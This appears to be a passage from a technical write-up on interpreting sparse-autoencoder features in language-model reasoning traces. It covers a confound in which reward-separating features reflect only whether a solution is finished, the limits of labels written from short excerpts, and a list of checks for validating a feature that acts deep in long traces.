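Some researchers use the rewards from reinforcement learning to look for features that distinguish good reasoning from bad. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, trained an SAE on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B as it read 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions from a public collection. They measured how well the features separated the two groups with a silhouette score, which is close to 0 when groups overlap and 1 when they are fully separate. A subset of the features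 separated the groups clearly, with a score of 0.79, while the full set of 16,384 features scored 0.005.

Most of that separation seems to reflect whether the solution was finished. Of the high-reward solutions, 99% had a boxed answer and all had closed the thinking block, compared with 69% and 83% of the low-reward ones. In a set of this size, that means about 320 solutions had no boxed answer, 310 of them low-reward. A feature that responds to a boxed answer would therefore look like a feature for good reasoning.

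Nagilla and colleagues measured this with simple classifiers trained without access to activations. A classifier using only the words and short phrases in the text ranked a high-reward solution above a low-reward one 75% of the time on held-out data. Another, using only length, the closed block and the boxed answer, did so 70% of the time, with an uncertainty of 20 points. The second figure is too imprecise to rely on, but the first shows that the labels can be predicted without looking inside the model.

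They also chose features that separated the groups and then measured the separation on the same data, which inflates the 0.79. When they repeated the procedure with an SAE trained on ordinary text, no single feature met their threshold for separating the groups. They trained their own SAE for only 500 steps with batches of 16 and report single runs, so its features are weak evidence, but the warning about labels doesn't depend on them.

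This problem could be worse on long traces. Evaluations usually stop a model after a fixed number of tokens, and a trace that reaches the limit has no boxed answer, so it gets no reward for correctness. Comparing correct with incorrect traces would then partly compare finished traces with truncated ones.

### Labels written from short excerpts

People who browse a released SAE usually rely on labels that a language model wrote from examples. For the OpenMOSS SAEs trained on traces, Neuronpedia takes these examples from its 128-token excerpts. GPT-4o-mini labeled feature 1248 at layer 15 "mathematical concepts and equations involving integers and variables". This label would fit almost any passage in OpenR1-Math, yet the feature is active on only 0.12% of tokens, so it must respond to something narrower. The label also doesn't explain why the next tokens the feature promotes most include "alone",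 "part" and "contribution".

Short excerpts cause two problems for a feature that depends on distant text. For example, a feature might be active when the model returns to an approach it abandoned 5,000 tokens earlier. If the model processes only the excerpt, the feature may never become active. If it does, a labeller who sees only the excerpt will see the model starting some algebra and probably label the feature "algebra". Running the model on the whole trace fixes the first problem. Fixing the second also requires showing the labeller the earlier attempt, or at least a summary of the trace so far.

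### Checks for a feature that acts deep in a trace

Suppose a researcher believes that a feature tracks when the model returns to an abandoned approach, thousands of tokens into a trace. The following checks would test that claim, ordered roughly from least to most effort.

1. Write down what should activate the feature and what should not. Choose the feature on one set of problems and run all the later checks on another.

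2. Record the feature at every token of complete traces for the test problems. Ask someone who can read the whole trace, but can't see the feature, to mark each return to an abandoned approach. Report missed returns and false alarms separately for each band of trace depth.

3. Compare the feature with a simple word detector. Suppose the test traces contain 600 cue words, of which 450 begin a real return, and another 50 returns without a cue word. A detector that responds to every cue word would find 90% of the returns and be right 75% of the time. The informative cases are the 150 cue words without a return and the 50 returns without a cue word, so the feature needs its own score on those 200.

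4. Edit the words and leave the reasoning alone. Remove "Wait" or "going back to" from real returns, and insert the same words where the model simply continues. Process each edited passage with its full earlier trace. The feature should follow the return and not the phrase.

5. Edit the distant text and leave the nearby words alone. Keep the last 1,000 tokens identical, but replace the earlier attempt with an unrelated one, so that the approach is now new. If the feature is just as active as before, it isn't tracking a return. This is the most direct test of a claim about long-range context, and excerpts of 64 or 128 tokens can't provide it.

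6. Match the traces being compared. If the claim is that returns lead to correct answers, use only finished traces with a boxed answer, and compare correct and incorrect traces of the same problem at similar lengths.

7. Put other features through the same checks. Features with a well-understood trigger show whether a good feature can pass. Random features with a similar frequency and strength show how often a feature passes by luck.

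8. Intervene late in the trace. Copy the first 8,000 tokens, subtract the feature's contribution from every later activation and let the model continue. Do the same with random directions, matching the size of the change. Count how often the model returns to an earlier approach as well as how often it gets the right answer. Detecting a fall from 50% to 40% with 80% probability takes about 385 independent continuations per condition, so they should come from many problems.

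9. Train another SAE with a different seed and look for a feature, or a small group of features, that is active at the same places. If there is none, the finding may be specific to the original SAE.
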